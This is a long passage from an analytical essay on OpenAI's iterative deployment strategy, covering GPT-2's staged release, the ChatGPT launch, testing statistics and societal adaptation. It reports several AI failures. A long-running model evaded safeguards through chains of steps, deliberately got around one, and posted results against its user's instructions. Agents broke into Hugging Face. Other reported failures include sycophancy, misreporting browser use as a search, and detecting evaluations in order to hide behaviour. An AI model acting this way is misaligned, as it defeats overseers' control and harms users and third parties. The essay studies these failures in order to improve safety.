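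The best evidence for OpenAI's version is a passage quoting its Charter, which predicted that safety concerns would reduce what the company published. OpenAI wrote that GPT-2 might be the early beginning of such concerns and that they might grow over time. So OpenAI was partly rehearsing for stronger models. But rehearsing makes as much sense for a danger that grows gradually as for one that arrives suddenly. Some people at OpenAI may have privately expected a sudden AGI, which public posts can't rule out, but OpenAI didn't give that as a reason at the time.

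OpenAI has also given the same account as Brundage. In its 2024 comment to the government, OpenAI said that it had released GPT-2 in stages and had felt confident enough to publish the full weights because it had seen no significant misuse. It counted both products and published weights as examples of iterative deployment. In April 2026, Altman also traced the strategy to GPT-2. The 2025 account differs from these, and OpenAI may have revised it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which OpenAI wrote that it "didn't release the model". The page now reads "didn't initially release", which is correct.

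OpenAI could have been too cautious even if Brundage is right about its reasons. At the time, The Gradient's open letter *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged the company to publish, while a second article in the magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended withholding the full model. OpenAI had found no misuse by November, but this is weak evidence that the caution was excessive, because OpenAI learned it by releasing the model in steps. The delay kept the full model from other researchers for nine months. It probably didn't prevent much, because by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

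Brundage's criticism about the burden of proof is less convincing, though he has a point. In May 2019 OpenAI hoped that research would "give us the confidence to publish larger models", so it wanted reassurance before each release. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", which makes release the default and means that caution has to be justified. But OpenAI did not demand overwhelming evidence of danger in the 2025 text. It said the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might limit a risky model to trusted users or release only tools made by the model.

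The burden of proof matters most when a new system is unlike earlier ones. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that the changes between OpenAI's systems would always be minor. When records from earlier systems are little help in judging a new one, a developer that requires evidence of safety before release would have to wait and run more tests, while one that delays only on evidence of danger would release it.

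## The startup habit of shipping early

Silicon Valley treated release as the default long before OpenAI did. Investors told founders to launch a small version of a product quickly, watch people use it, improve it and repeat. Altman got this advice as a young founder and later gave it to many others, so OpenAI's case for gradual release may come partly from it. The advice was meant for small software companies and may not suit AI.

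### The advice

Paul Graham co-founded Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains new startups. In *The Hardest Lessons for Startups to Learn*, Graham (2006) put "Release Early" first on his list. He told founders to get a minimal first version out fast, though not one full of bugs, and improve it based on users' reactions. He thought perhaps the most important reason to do this was that founders work harder once a product is public. He also argued that it's dangerous for founders to guess what users will like, because they don't know who their users will be.

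Graham's example was Wufoo, a company that released its tool for building online forms before the underlying database. About 83,000 people tried it. Linux users complained that it relied too much on Flash, a browser plug-in, and Wufoo rewrote the software before more of it depended on Flash.

Eric Ries turned similar advice into a method called the lean startup. He introduced it in 2008 and published a best-selling book about it in 2011, according to Tilburg University's *Lean Startup*. To avoid wasting time and money on things nobody wants, a company builds something small, measures how customers react, learns from this and builds again. In lecture slides that LSE (2012) published, Ries told founders to "Minimize TOTAL time through the loop".

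Y Combinator's standard advice to founders includes launching early. *YC's Essential Startup Advice* says that launching a mediocre product and talking to customers is much better than waiting to build a perfect one, provided the product is useful enough to outweigh its flaws. Mack (2016), in *The Art of Shipping Early and Often*, remembered the advice as launching "well before you think you're ready".

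### Altman's years at Y Combinator

Altman started his first company, Loopt, at 19, and it was one of the first companies Y Combinator funded. Graham thanked him for reading drafts of the 2006 essay. Altman joined Y Combinator after another company acquired Loopt, and was its president from 2014 to 2019.

In November 2015, a month before Altman helped found OpenAI, his *Startup Playbook* (2015) collected Y Combinator's advice for people new to startups. In a passage quoted in an online discussion of the playbook, he told founders to watch people use the product, work out which parts were sub-par and improve them. "Then do it again", he wrote, and he wanted this cycle to be a company's "number one focus".

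The February 2023 essay has much the same idea, with OpenAI wanting "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Graham had also written that no product idea could be as clever as the ones founders discover by "smashing a beam of prototypes into a beam of users". Altman later made a similar point when he said that the public finds things OpenAI can't imagine. But Ries wanted the loop to be as fast as possible, while OpenAI wanted careful iteration and said its decisions would need more caution "than many users would like". Disappointing users for the sake of caution also goes against most of Graham's advice.

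The evidence shows that Altman knew the startup doctrine, taught it and later used similar language, but it is an inference that he based OpenAI's strategy on it. The 2023 essay doesn't mention Y Combinator, and in 2026 Altman traced iterative deployment to OpenAI's nervousness about GPT-2. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, he did credit his time at Y Combinator with helping him tell within five days that ChatGPT's growth would continue, because he had watched companies such as Airbnb and Dropbox take off.

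OpenAI also began differently from a startup. Altman told Stratechery that it was one of six Y Combinator research projects and had no product, or even a plan for one. An engineering manager who joined in October 2020, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?*, said the group for turning research into products was "brand new" at the time. When OpenAI started selling products, it broke another startup rule. Brockman said, in remarks reported by Fortune (2023), that founders are supposed to begin with a problem, but OpenAI had "a technology in search of the solution".

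### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI first thought of a chat interface as a way to improve its language models, since conversation gives a model constant feedback. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that early testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI tried building expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but lacked the data. Brockman said the company then released the general chatbot almost as a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

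Accounts differ on who decided to launch ChatGPT. Two members of the team told The Verge (*Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, 2024) that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had the deciding vote. He and Altman both wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly. Altman told Stratechery that most people were against launching with GPT-3.5 and that "finally I just said, 'Let's do it'". Both accounts could be right, if Altman gave his approval and Schulman settled the date. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Altman approved the launch about two weeks before the release. But Mark Chen, later OpenAI's chief research officer, said on OpenAI's podcast that there was still "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch.

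Altman's reason is the best evidence that the launch was a deliberate step in a gradual release. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and had planned to introduce it together with the chat interface. Altman thought that people who had seen neither would experience the two at once as "a pass of the Turing test", meaning that a machine could converse like a person, so he wanted to release the interface first, with the weaker model. But he gave this explanation more than two years later, when gradual release was already OpenAI's official strategy. An article quoted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* gives him another motive, beating a competitor to market. The gap between the two releases was also short. OpenAI at the time planned to release GPT-4 in January, and it reached the public through Microsoft's Bing in February.

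Inside OpenAI, ChatGPT's launch was called a "low-key research preview", and managers told staff not to call it a product launch. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, says in Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that it was partly an attempt to fix the model's flaws using public feedback. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened. The team did test for safety before the launch, spending a two-week sprint largely on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, according to The Verge.

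In an internal poll, most OpenAI employees guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and colleagues called a guess of a million wildly optimistic. Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". Within hours of the launch, traffic from Japan had crashed the servers, and ChatGPT reached a million users within days. The Verge put the number of users after two months at more than 30 million, far below UBS's estimate.

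The startup loop worked as Graham would have hoped. Within weeks the team was releasing updates based on complaints, such as that the answers were too long. The launch was less successful at preparing society gradually, because OpenAI controlled how capable the model was but not how suddenly the public would encounter it. OpenAI had meant to "drip feed" the public's awareness of AI, as Capital Brief put it, but got a "tsunami". Many schools rushed to ban ChatGPT, and Google declared an emergency.

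### Working at OpenAI in 2025

By 2025 OpenAI was much larger but still worked in a similar way. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer and former startup founder, worked there for about a year from May 2024, while its staff grew from just over 1,000 to more than 3,000. His *Reflections on OpenAI* (calv.info) describes a "strong bias to action", with small groups starting projects without asking permission. He helped build Codex, an agent that writes software and shares its name with an earlier OpenAI programming model. A team of about 17 went from the first lines of code to a public launch in seven weeks. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and wrote that the experience "reminded me of being back at YC" (the startup accelerator Y Combinator).

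French-Owen thought outsiders underestimated how much OpenAI cared about safety. He saw many people working on it, but more on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons than on theoretical ones such as AI systems seeking power. A company that learns mainly from its users might well end up with that balance, because users run into hate speech every day but may see no sign of power-seeking until a model is very capable. He also said most of the safety work went unpublished, so people outside OpenAI could learn little from it.

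Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher who left for Anthropic in 2024, was much harsher. He claimed that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Verge. He and French-Owen could both be right, since a company can employ many safety staff and still overrule them when a launch is near.

### Other possible origins

OpenAI's founders had an earlier reason to give people access to AI. According to *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (Yao, 2023), in 2015 they wanted to share their research freely so that anyone could build good AI to offset what bad actors built. That ideal may well explain the essay's enthusiasm for wide access. But it isn't a reason to release systems in small steps or to watch how people use them, and a lab that followed it strictly would have published GPT-3 instead of keeping it on its own computers.

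In 2025, OpenAI explained its approach by saying it had come to see AI progress as continuous. That view would make gradual release sensible, though Brundage disputes OpenAI's account of the history.

Money is the simplest explanation for why OpenAI had products at all. Documents that Kahn obtained projected revenue of less than $30 million and a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022. OpenAI was also raising money when ChatGPT came out, though it said the timing was a coincidence. But a need for revenue doesn't explain why OpenAI released a free chatbot built on its weaker model when it could have waited two months for GPT-4.

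The startup habit and the wish to beat a competitor together explain that choice, so the habit probably accounts for the speed and form of the ChatGPT launch better than the other explanations do. It is less convincing as the source of the whole strategy, because OpenAI had already given safety reasons for releasing GPT-2 in stages. Even if the strategy came from Y Combinator, it could still be right for AI.

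### Does the advice carry over to AI?

Graham based his advice on which companies survived. He had seen many startups die because they released too slowly and none because they released too quickly, though he granted that a startup could die from releasing a buggy product and fixing it too slowly. He also noted that half the companies in a typical venture fund fail, while one or two spectacular successes pay for the rest. Launching early is a good bet for an investor with money in dozens of companies, but humanity can't spread its risk that way.

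In Coding Horror's *Version 1 Sucks, But Ship It Anyway*, the programmer Jeff Atwood reassured perfectionists that disappointment with a first version is "inevitable… but fixable". He's right about most software. Failures like Wufoo's problem with Flash are minor, they affect the company or people who chose to use the product, and the company can undo them.

A chatbot meets these conditions only in part. Most bad answers do little harm, and OpenAI can correct the model for everyone at once. But some people use ChatGPT for medical advice or therapy, where a bad answer can do damage that a later update won't repair. ChatGPT also affects people who never chose to use it, such as teachers marking essays it wrote, targets of AI-written scams, and people in lawsuits where a filing cites a case that ChatGPT made up.

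How much harm an agent that can use tools might do if released early depends on what it is allowed to do. Codex works in a separate environment and proposes changes to the code, which a person can reject, so many of its mistakes do little damage and are easy to undo. An agent that can send emails, spend money or delete files has no such protection unless its makers add some, and the people it harms may not be its users. In 2026, for example, agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not volunteered to test them.

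Releasing AGI might cause an existential catastrophe, which would do unlimited harm, affect everyone and be impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would act as if the risks were existential. Graham's advice to ship early can therefore support releasing weaker systems before AGI, as long as what people learn from them also applies to AGI, but it doesn't support releasing AGI itself to see what happens.

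Defenders of early release reply that a company that waits for perfection ends up with an untested system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Rachitsky in *How ChatGPT accidentally became the fastest-growing product in history* that "You won't know what to polish until after you ship". ChatGPT's launch supports him. OpenAI had shared the prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and its staff's predictions of how many people would use it were off by a factor of 20 or more. They probably couldn't have predicted everything the public would do with it either. If they had waited for GPT-4, they would have made the same discoveries with a more capable model.

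This is a good defence of the ChatGPT launch but a weaker general rule, because a company can test a product hard for danger before release and still leave it unpolished. Turley himself was more careful about agents that could act for hours with access to all of a user's things. "The last thing I want is a big bang release", he told The Verge, and he planned to add such abilities to ChatGPT as gradually as possible. But before any user tried a new ability, OpenAI would still have to decide whether a mistake would be minor enough to learn from.

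## Learning about safety from real use

A mistake in one conversation makes AI safer only if it leads to a better model for everyone. For that to happen, someone has to detect the mistake, and engineers have to diagnose its cause, write a test that reproduces the failure, and change the model or its safeguards until the test passes. They then release the new version, and the process repeats as people use it.

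*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) gives an example of the first three steps. A ChatGPT user asked for an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The user ran it and complained that all their data was gone. Another AI model reviewed the conversation and concluded that ChatGPT should have asked what the user meant or chosen a less destructive method. Engineers could turn ambiguous requests like this one into a test and train the next version to ask first. Without the test, a later update might bring the fault back unnoticed.

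Most failures are harder to detect, because there are too many conversations for people to read. Sheahan had AI models look for past conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The models also found some faults that the users didn't seem to have noticed.

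### Why tests miss rare failures

Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of a million. Testing it in 10,000 conversations gives OpenAI about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure. If people then have 100 million conversations with the model every day, the failure happens about 100 times a day.

A clean test result therefore provides fairly little information about rare failures. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a developer that sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

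| Test conversations | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure | Highest likely failure rate if all tests go well | Failures a day at that rate, in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in a million | 100 |

These figures assume that the test conversations are a random sample of what users will do. Expert attackers can find failures more often than the figures suggest, because they look for situations in which a model is likely to fail. Testers who write their own prompts can also find failures much less often, since no number of tests will reveal a failure that only happens in a situation none of them thought of.

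Rare failures are still hard to find in real use. If a model has 100 million conversations a day and fails in 100 of them, an automated reviewer that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will bury those failures among about 100,000 false alarms. A complaint from a user whose spreadsheet the model emptied is much more useful than one of these flags. Failures that nobody complains about may go on for a long time, however many people use the model.

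### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI can now get some of the benefit of real use before it releases a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how staff take recent conversations with an older model, delete the last answer in each, and have the new model write a replacement. They then look for bad behaviour in the new answers and estimate how common it will be after release.

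Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four models that the public used between August 2025 and March 2026. They looked at kinds of bad behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In 13 cases they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in 7.

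The frequency estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. For example, "calculator hacking" is when a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in every 100,000 answers, but it did so 35.2 times. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which better engineering might fix.

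OpenAI said the method couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that rate could still happen almost 500 times in 100 million messages.

This research partly supports the case for gradual release, because the best source of realistic conversations is an earlier model that people are already using. But it also means that OpenAI can learn some of what a release would reveal about its next model without releasing it. Even a lab with no users, such as Safe Superintelligence, could do something similar with public conversations. When OpenAI's researchers used 100,000 of these from the WildChat collection, their average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

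The study also has some evidence that lessons carry over between similar models. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a simple guess that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation did better in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. The previous model's record was therefore already a good guide for many kinds of behaviour. But all of these models came from one series, and OpenAI most needs to learn about changes that such a guess would miss.

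### Misuse of GPT-3

By March 2022, OpenAI had nearly two years of experience with the GPT-3 API. It had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which organised groups spread misleading political content, and for people using Codex to write malware. OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It hadn't expected some kinds of misuse at all, and others were more common than it had expected.

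OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because people running earlier influence operations had written long articles by hand. After a pilot study with longer outputs, it concluded that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

Existing academic tests often didn't match the risks OpenAI saw in practice, so the company built its own software to detect content such as hate speech and violence. It also used this software to clean the training data for later models.

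OpenAI could hardly have learned this in private, because its staff had no reason to try selling fake cures. But it could only count the misuse it caught, and it gave no figure more precise than "hundreds". It also admitted being slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy. Outsiders can't tell from this account how much misuse OpenAI missed or whether the total went down.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

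On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In training, OpenAI rewards a model's answers using several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, which had each seemed beneficial alone, together probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

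OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model to see how it behaves, said the new version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the test results, and it relied on the results.

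The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try certain models early and to announce even small updates.

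OpenAI corrected this mistake quickly. But the episode is a poor example of real use revealing what private testing can't, because some private testers had noticed a problem and OpenAI launched anyway. Users' approval probably helped cause the fault, through the thumbs-up signal, and then helped persuade OpenAI that the update was good. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). People may like answers that are bad for them, so a developer that measures only what users like can draw the wrong conclusion even from a very large number of them.

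OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. It learned this from the public, and its testers probably couldn't have told it.

### The long-running model of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the long-running model it had been using internally often kept trying when it met a restriction, and sometimes found a way around it. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this new behavior. Its safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, and the model could reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

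OpenAI paused access to the model and created new tests based on the failures. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows an entire task and can pause it, and made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since.

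This is the most complete example of the loop, and OpenAI went through it before the public could use the model. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI tested its safeguards on the same failures they were built to catch, and several weeks isn't long for a model whose faults appear only in long tasks.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that iterative development can work if a developer uses it to find the underlying problem. He wrote that a developer that keeps patching the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI seems to have done some of both. Training the model to remember its instructions addresses one cause of disobedience, while the monitor catches disobedience whatever the cause. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because in at least one case the model had written that it was deliberately getting around a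 safeguard.

### When a developer can learn from a failure

A developer can learn from a failure if someone notices it, can trace its cause, and can still correct it, all before the next model arrives. The sycophantic update met these conditions unusually well because the flattery was obvious within days, OpenAI knew which changes it had just made, and it still had the old version.

Slow harms are much harder to learn from. Someone might ask a chatbot for advice every day and, after a year, find it hard to make a decision without it. Every conversation could look helpful, and the user might feel better after each one, so a search for worsening moods would find nothing. Even if the user later noticed the problem, it would be hard to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else that happened that year. OpenAI would probably also have replaced the model several times, since the public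 used four successive models in the eight months that the simulation study covered.

In May 2025, OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on its models, but their work wasn't yet part of its launch checks. A developer could study harms that develop slowly by following volunteers for a year or more and comparing them with similar people who don't use the product. Such a study would require real use, but companies that release a new model every few months tend not to have the patience for it.

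### Models that recognise tests

Failures can also be hard to see because a model may detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and change its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour as the company's three ways of checking a model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI said in the same document that each generation of models detects tests more easily. The clues might include invented data or an obstacle that seems deliberately placed. Newer models may therefore detect tests that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

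People usually worry that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The Decoder reported on a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined training methods meant to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals. There were signs that the models detected they were being tested, so it was unclear how far to trust the results.

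But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of the Codex agent. All six did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test. In 57 to 84 percent of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with only 5 to 23 percent of real cases.

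The models' behavior seemed to depend on what they thought the test was for. Infobae reports that they respected the warning in 61 percent of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about this. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they respected the warning in only 23 percent, presumably because they took it for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot. They had only six models and could match tests to real cases only roughly, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

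These results strengthen the case for learning from use, because they show that a test can be misleading in either direction. Replayed conversations also help, because GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of them as tests, about the same as the 5.4 percent for real conversations, whereas it identified some conventional tests almost every time.

Real use reveals less about a model that deliberately hides its bad behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it thinks OpenAI is watching may also realise that OpenAI monitors ordinary conversations. It could then behave well in both tests and ordinary use until it found a chance to misbehave unmonitored. Researchers can sometimes catch such plans by reading a model's written reasoning, but only while that reasoning stays readable and honest. A year without incidents would be good evidence that a model isn't careless, but weaker evidence that it isn't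 waiting for such a chance.

### Lessons that don't carry over

In its March 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI acknowledged that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. For example, years of experience with models that gave up when they met a restriction had not prepared OpenAI's tests for the long-running model, which kept trying. That experience may also have made the old safeguards seem stronger than they were.

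Some lessons are more likely than others to hold after such a change. The finding that people misuse AI to sell dubious medicine will probably hold for any model that writes well, because it is mainly about people. The finding that a particular training signal causes flattery may not hold if OpenAI changes how it trains its models. Findings that a model respects its restrictions are the most important for controlling a superintelligence, but they are the least likely to last, because a more capable model may have ways around the restrictions that the old one didn't.

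Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, with proper precautions, but he expected abrupt changes that would make existing safety measures stop working. He thought the practice was useful only if developers also used it to work out when to stop. OpenAI paused in 2026, but only after the new model had misbehaved. To stop before a dangerous failure, it would need to recognise from earlier models that the next one would be different.

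### Could internal use teach most of this?

OpenAI learned a lot from the long-running model without releasing it publicly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, in which the company tests alignment and closely monitors behaviour.

But employees use a model much less than the public does, so they will miss more of the rare failures. OpenAI's simulation study drew on 120,000 sessions in which its staff used GPT-5.4 as an agent. In that many sessions, a failure that happens once in 10,000 would appear about 12 times, but a one-in-a-million failure would have only an 11 percent chance of appearing. Employees also use the model for a narrow range of work. They are unlikely to run scams, and they probably don't resemble the lonely or distressed people who ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

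OpenAI therefore learns little about misuse and emotional harm from internal use, but it can learn fairly well whether an agent obeys its instructions. Its staff give its agents long and difficult tasks and can inspect the results in more detail than most customers could. If the main purpose of gradual release is to learn how to control much more capable systems, OpenAI may be able to learn much of that without public release.

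Private use does leave the developer to judge its own work. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reported that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to study its models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to place six people inside the company for four months and to check, among other things, whether models had tried to undermine their developers during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but said it fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees.

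A model used only inside the company can still affect people outside it. The long-running model once posted its results on a public website against its user's instructions, and other people had used them before OpenAI could withdraw the post. OpenAI agents that had not been released to the public also broke into Hugging Face. An internal trial is safer than a public release only if the developer can contain the model, and the developer may discover during the trial that it can't.

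## How society is supposed to adapt, and how fast it has

Even if OpenAI could learn to control its models through internal use alone, schools, courts and water companies would still need to get ready for them. Altman argued that gradual release gives these institutions time to prepare, but OpenAI didn't explain in the 2023 essay how to tell whether they had used that time well.

### What adaptation means

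*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definition of adaptation. It defines adapting as changing other parts of society so that AI does less harm, without changing which AI capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. The idea is borrowed from climate policy, where building sea walls counts as adaptation because it reduces the damage from warming, whereas cutting carbon emissions reduces the warming.

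Holding capabilities fixed matters because harm can fall for reasons other than adaptation. Society has adapted if banks start phoning customers before making unusual payments and scammers using the same model then cheat fewer people. If OpenAI instead trains the model to refuse to write scam emails, fewer people may lose money, but only the model has changed.

Society can also adapt while total harm goes up. If better habits and defences cut the harm from each use of a model by 30 percent in a year while use doubles, total harm rises by 40 percent. Critics and companies would have to look at both harm per use and total harm to see that habits and defences have improved even though more people are getting hurt.

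Getting used to AI is different from adapting to it. Someone who is no longer amazed by voice cloning, but would still send money to a caller using a clone of their son's voice, is no safer than before. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that when computers became able to converse like people, "not much about the world changed", and it expected daily life to go on feeling "surprisingly constant" because people's ways of living have a lot of inertia. That is reassuring about disruption, but it isn't evidence that people have adapted, because daily life could feel the same whether they had adapted smoothly or not at all.

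OpenAI now talks more often about resilience. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, use the term for all the people, organisations and systems that could help a society "anticipate, withstand, adapt to, and rapidly recover from AI-driven disruptions" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Bernardi and colleagues use it more narrowly, for a society's capacity to adapt. In both senses, resilience is an ongoing ability that a society uses to adapt when a particular threat arises. For example, a country is resilient if it has an agency that can spot a new kind of cyberattack and get hospitals to fix their software. The hospitals have adapted to that attack once they have installed the fix.

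Altman and Pachocki's example of resilience is the car, which became widely beneficial because societies added seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. But the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba also compares AI with older technologies. He writes that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but that resilience to AI has to develop within years. He also writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that they now consider alignment "only one part of the puzzle".

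Only some regulation counts as adaptation. A law against using AI to deceive voters does, because it leaves the models unchanged and makes misusing them riskier. A rule that developers must test their models before release changes the models or who gets them, so Bernardi and colleagues put it in a separate category of "capability-modifying" measures. Altman's essay treats all regulation alike, as something that gradual release gives governments time for.

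### From release to adaptation

OpenAI's statements suggest four ways that releasing AI could lead society to adapt. People try the systems and form views from experience. Lawmakers see what the systems do, hear from voters who use them, and pass laws. People who protect computer networks, public health or elections build better defences. Businesses and workers change how they operate, and governments adjust taxes and benefits to match. The 2023 essay mentions experience, regulation and the economy, but OpenAI began to emphasize defenders only later.

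In all four cases, release only begins the process of adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues describe that process as a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, works out possible responses and chooses among them, then carries out the response and measures whether it worked. Public release mostly helps with identifying risks, because it shows what people do with a model. Choosing and carrying out a response takes money, expertise and agreement, which release doesn't provide. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were common knowledge.

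They do recommend staged release, but they class it as a way of controlling how AI spreads, which gives society more time to adapt. They write that some adaptation happens by itself, but that it usually needs deliberate planning. Altman's argument therefore depends on governments, companies and schools doing a lot of work that OpenAI can't do for them.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues sort this work by the stage of harm at which it takes effect. First someone uses an AI system in a way that could do damage, then the use succeeds, and then further consequences follow. A society can avoid the harmful use by making it harder or more costly, defend against it so that it fails, or remedy the consequences.

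A criminal might use a language model to write personalised emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal its designs. The company can avoid some of these emails by keeping its employees' names and addresses private. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers so that a thief can't tell which of the stolen designs are real.

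Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to three larger threats.

| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI-made fakes to manipulate an election | Make election interference a crime; have social media users prove they are human | Teach the public about fakes; trace where images and video come from | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the election |
| Terrorists use AI to attack power or water systems | Agree internationally to prosecute them; detect intrusions early | Use AI to find and fix weaknesses; share information about attacks | Keep backup systems; practise repairs; compensate victims |
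| Institutions hand important decisions to AI | Limit automation in high-stakes work until the systems prove trustworthy | Require human oversight; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI decision-makers; share reports of failures |

Public experience of AI helps with some of these measures much more than with others. People who have made fake pictures with AI are probably harder to fool with them. But using ChatGPT doesn't help a hospital install a backup generator. Experience might even make things worse when institutions hand over decisions to AI, because people who find AI useful will tend to rely on it more.

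### Adaptation buffers

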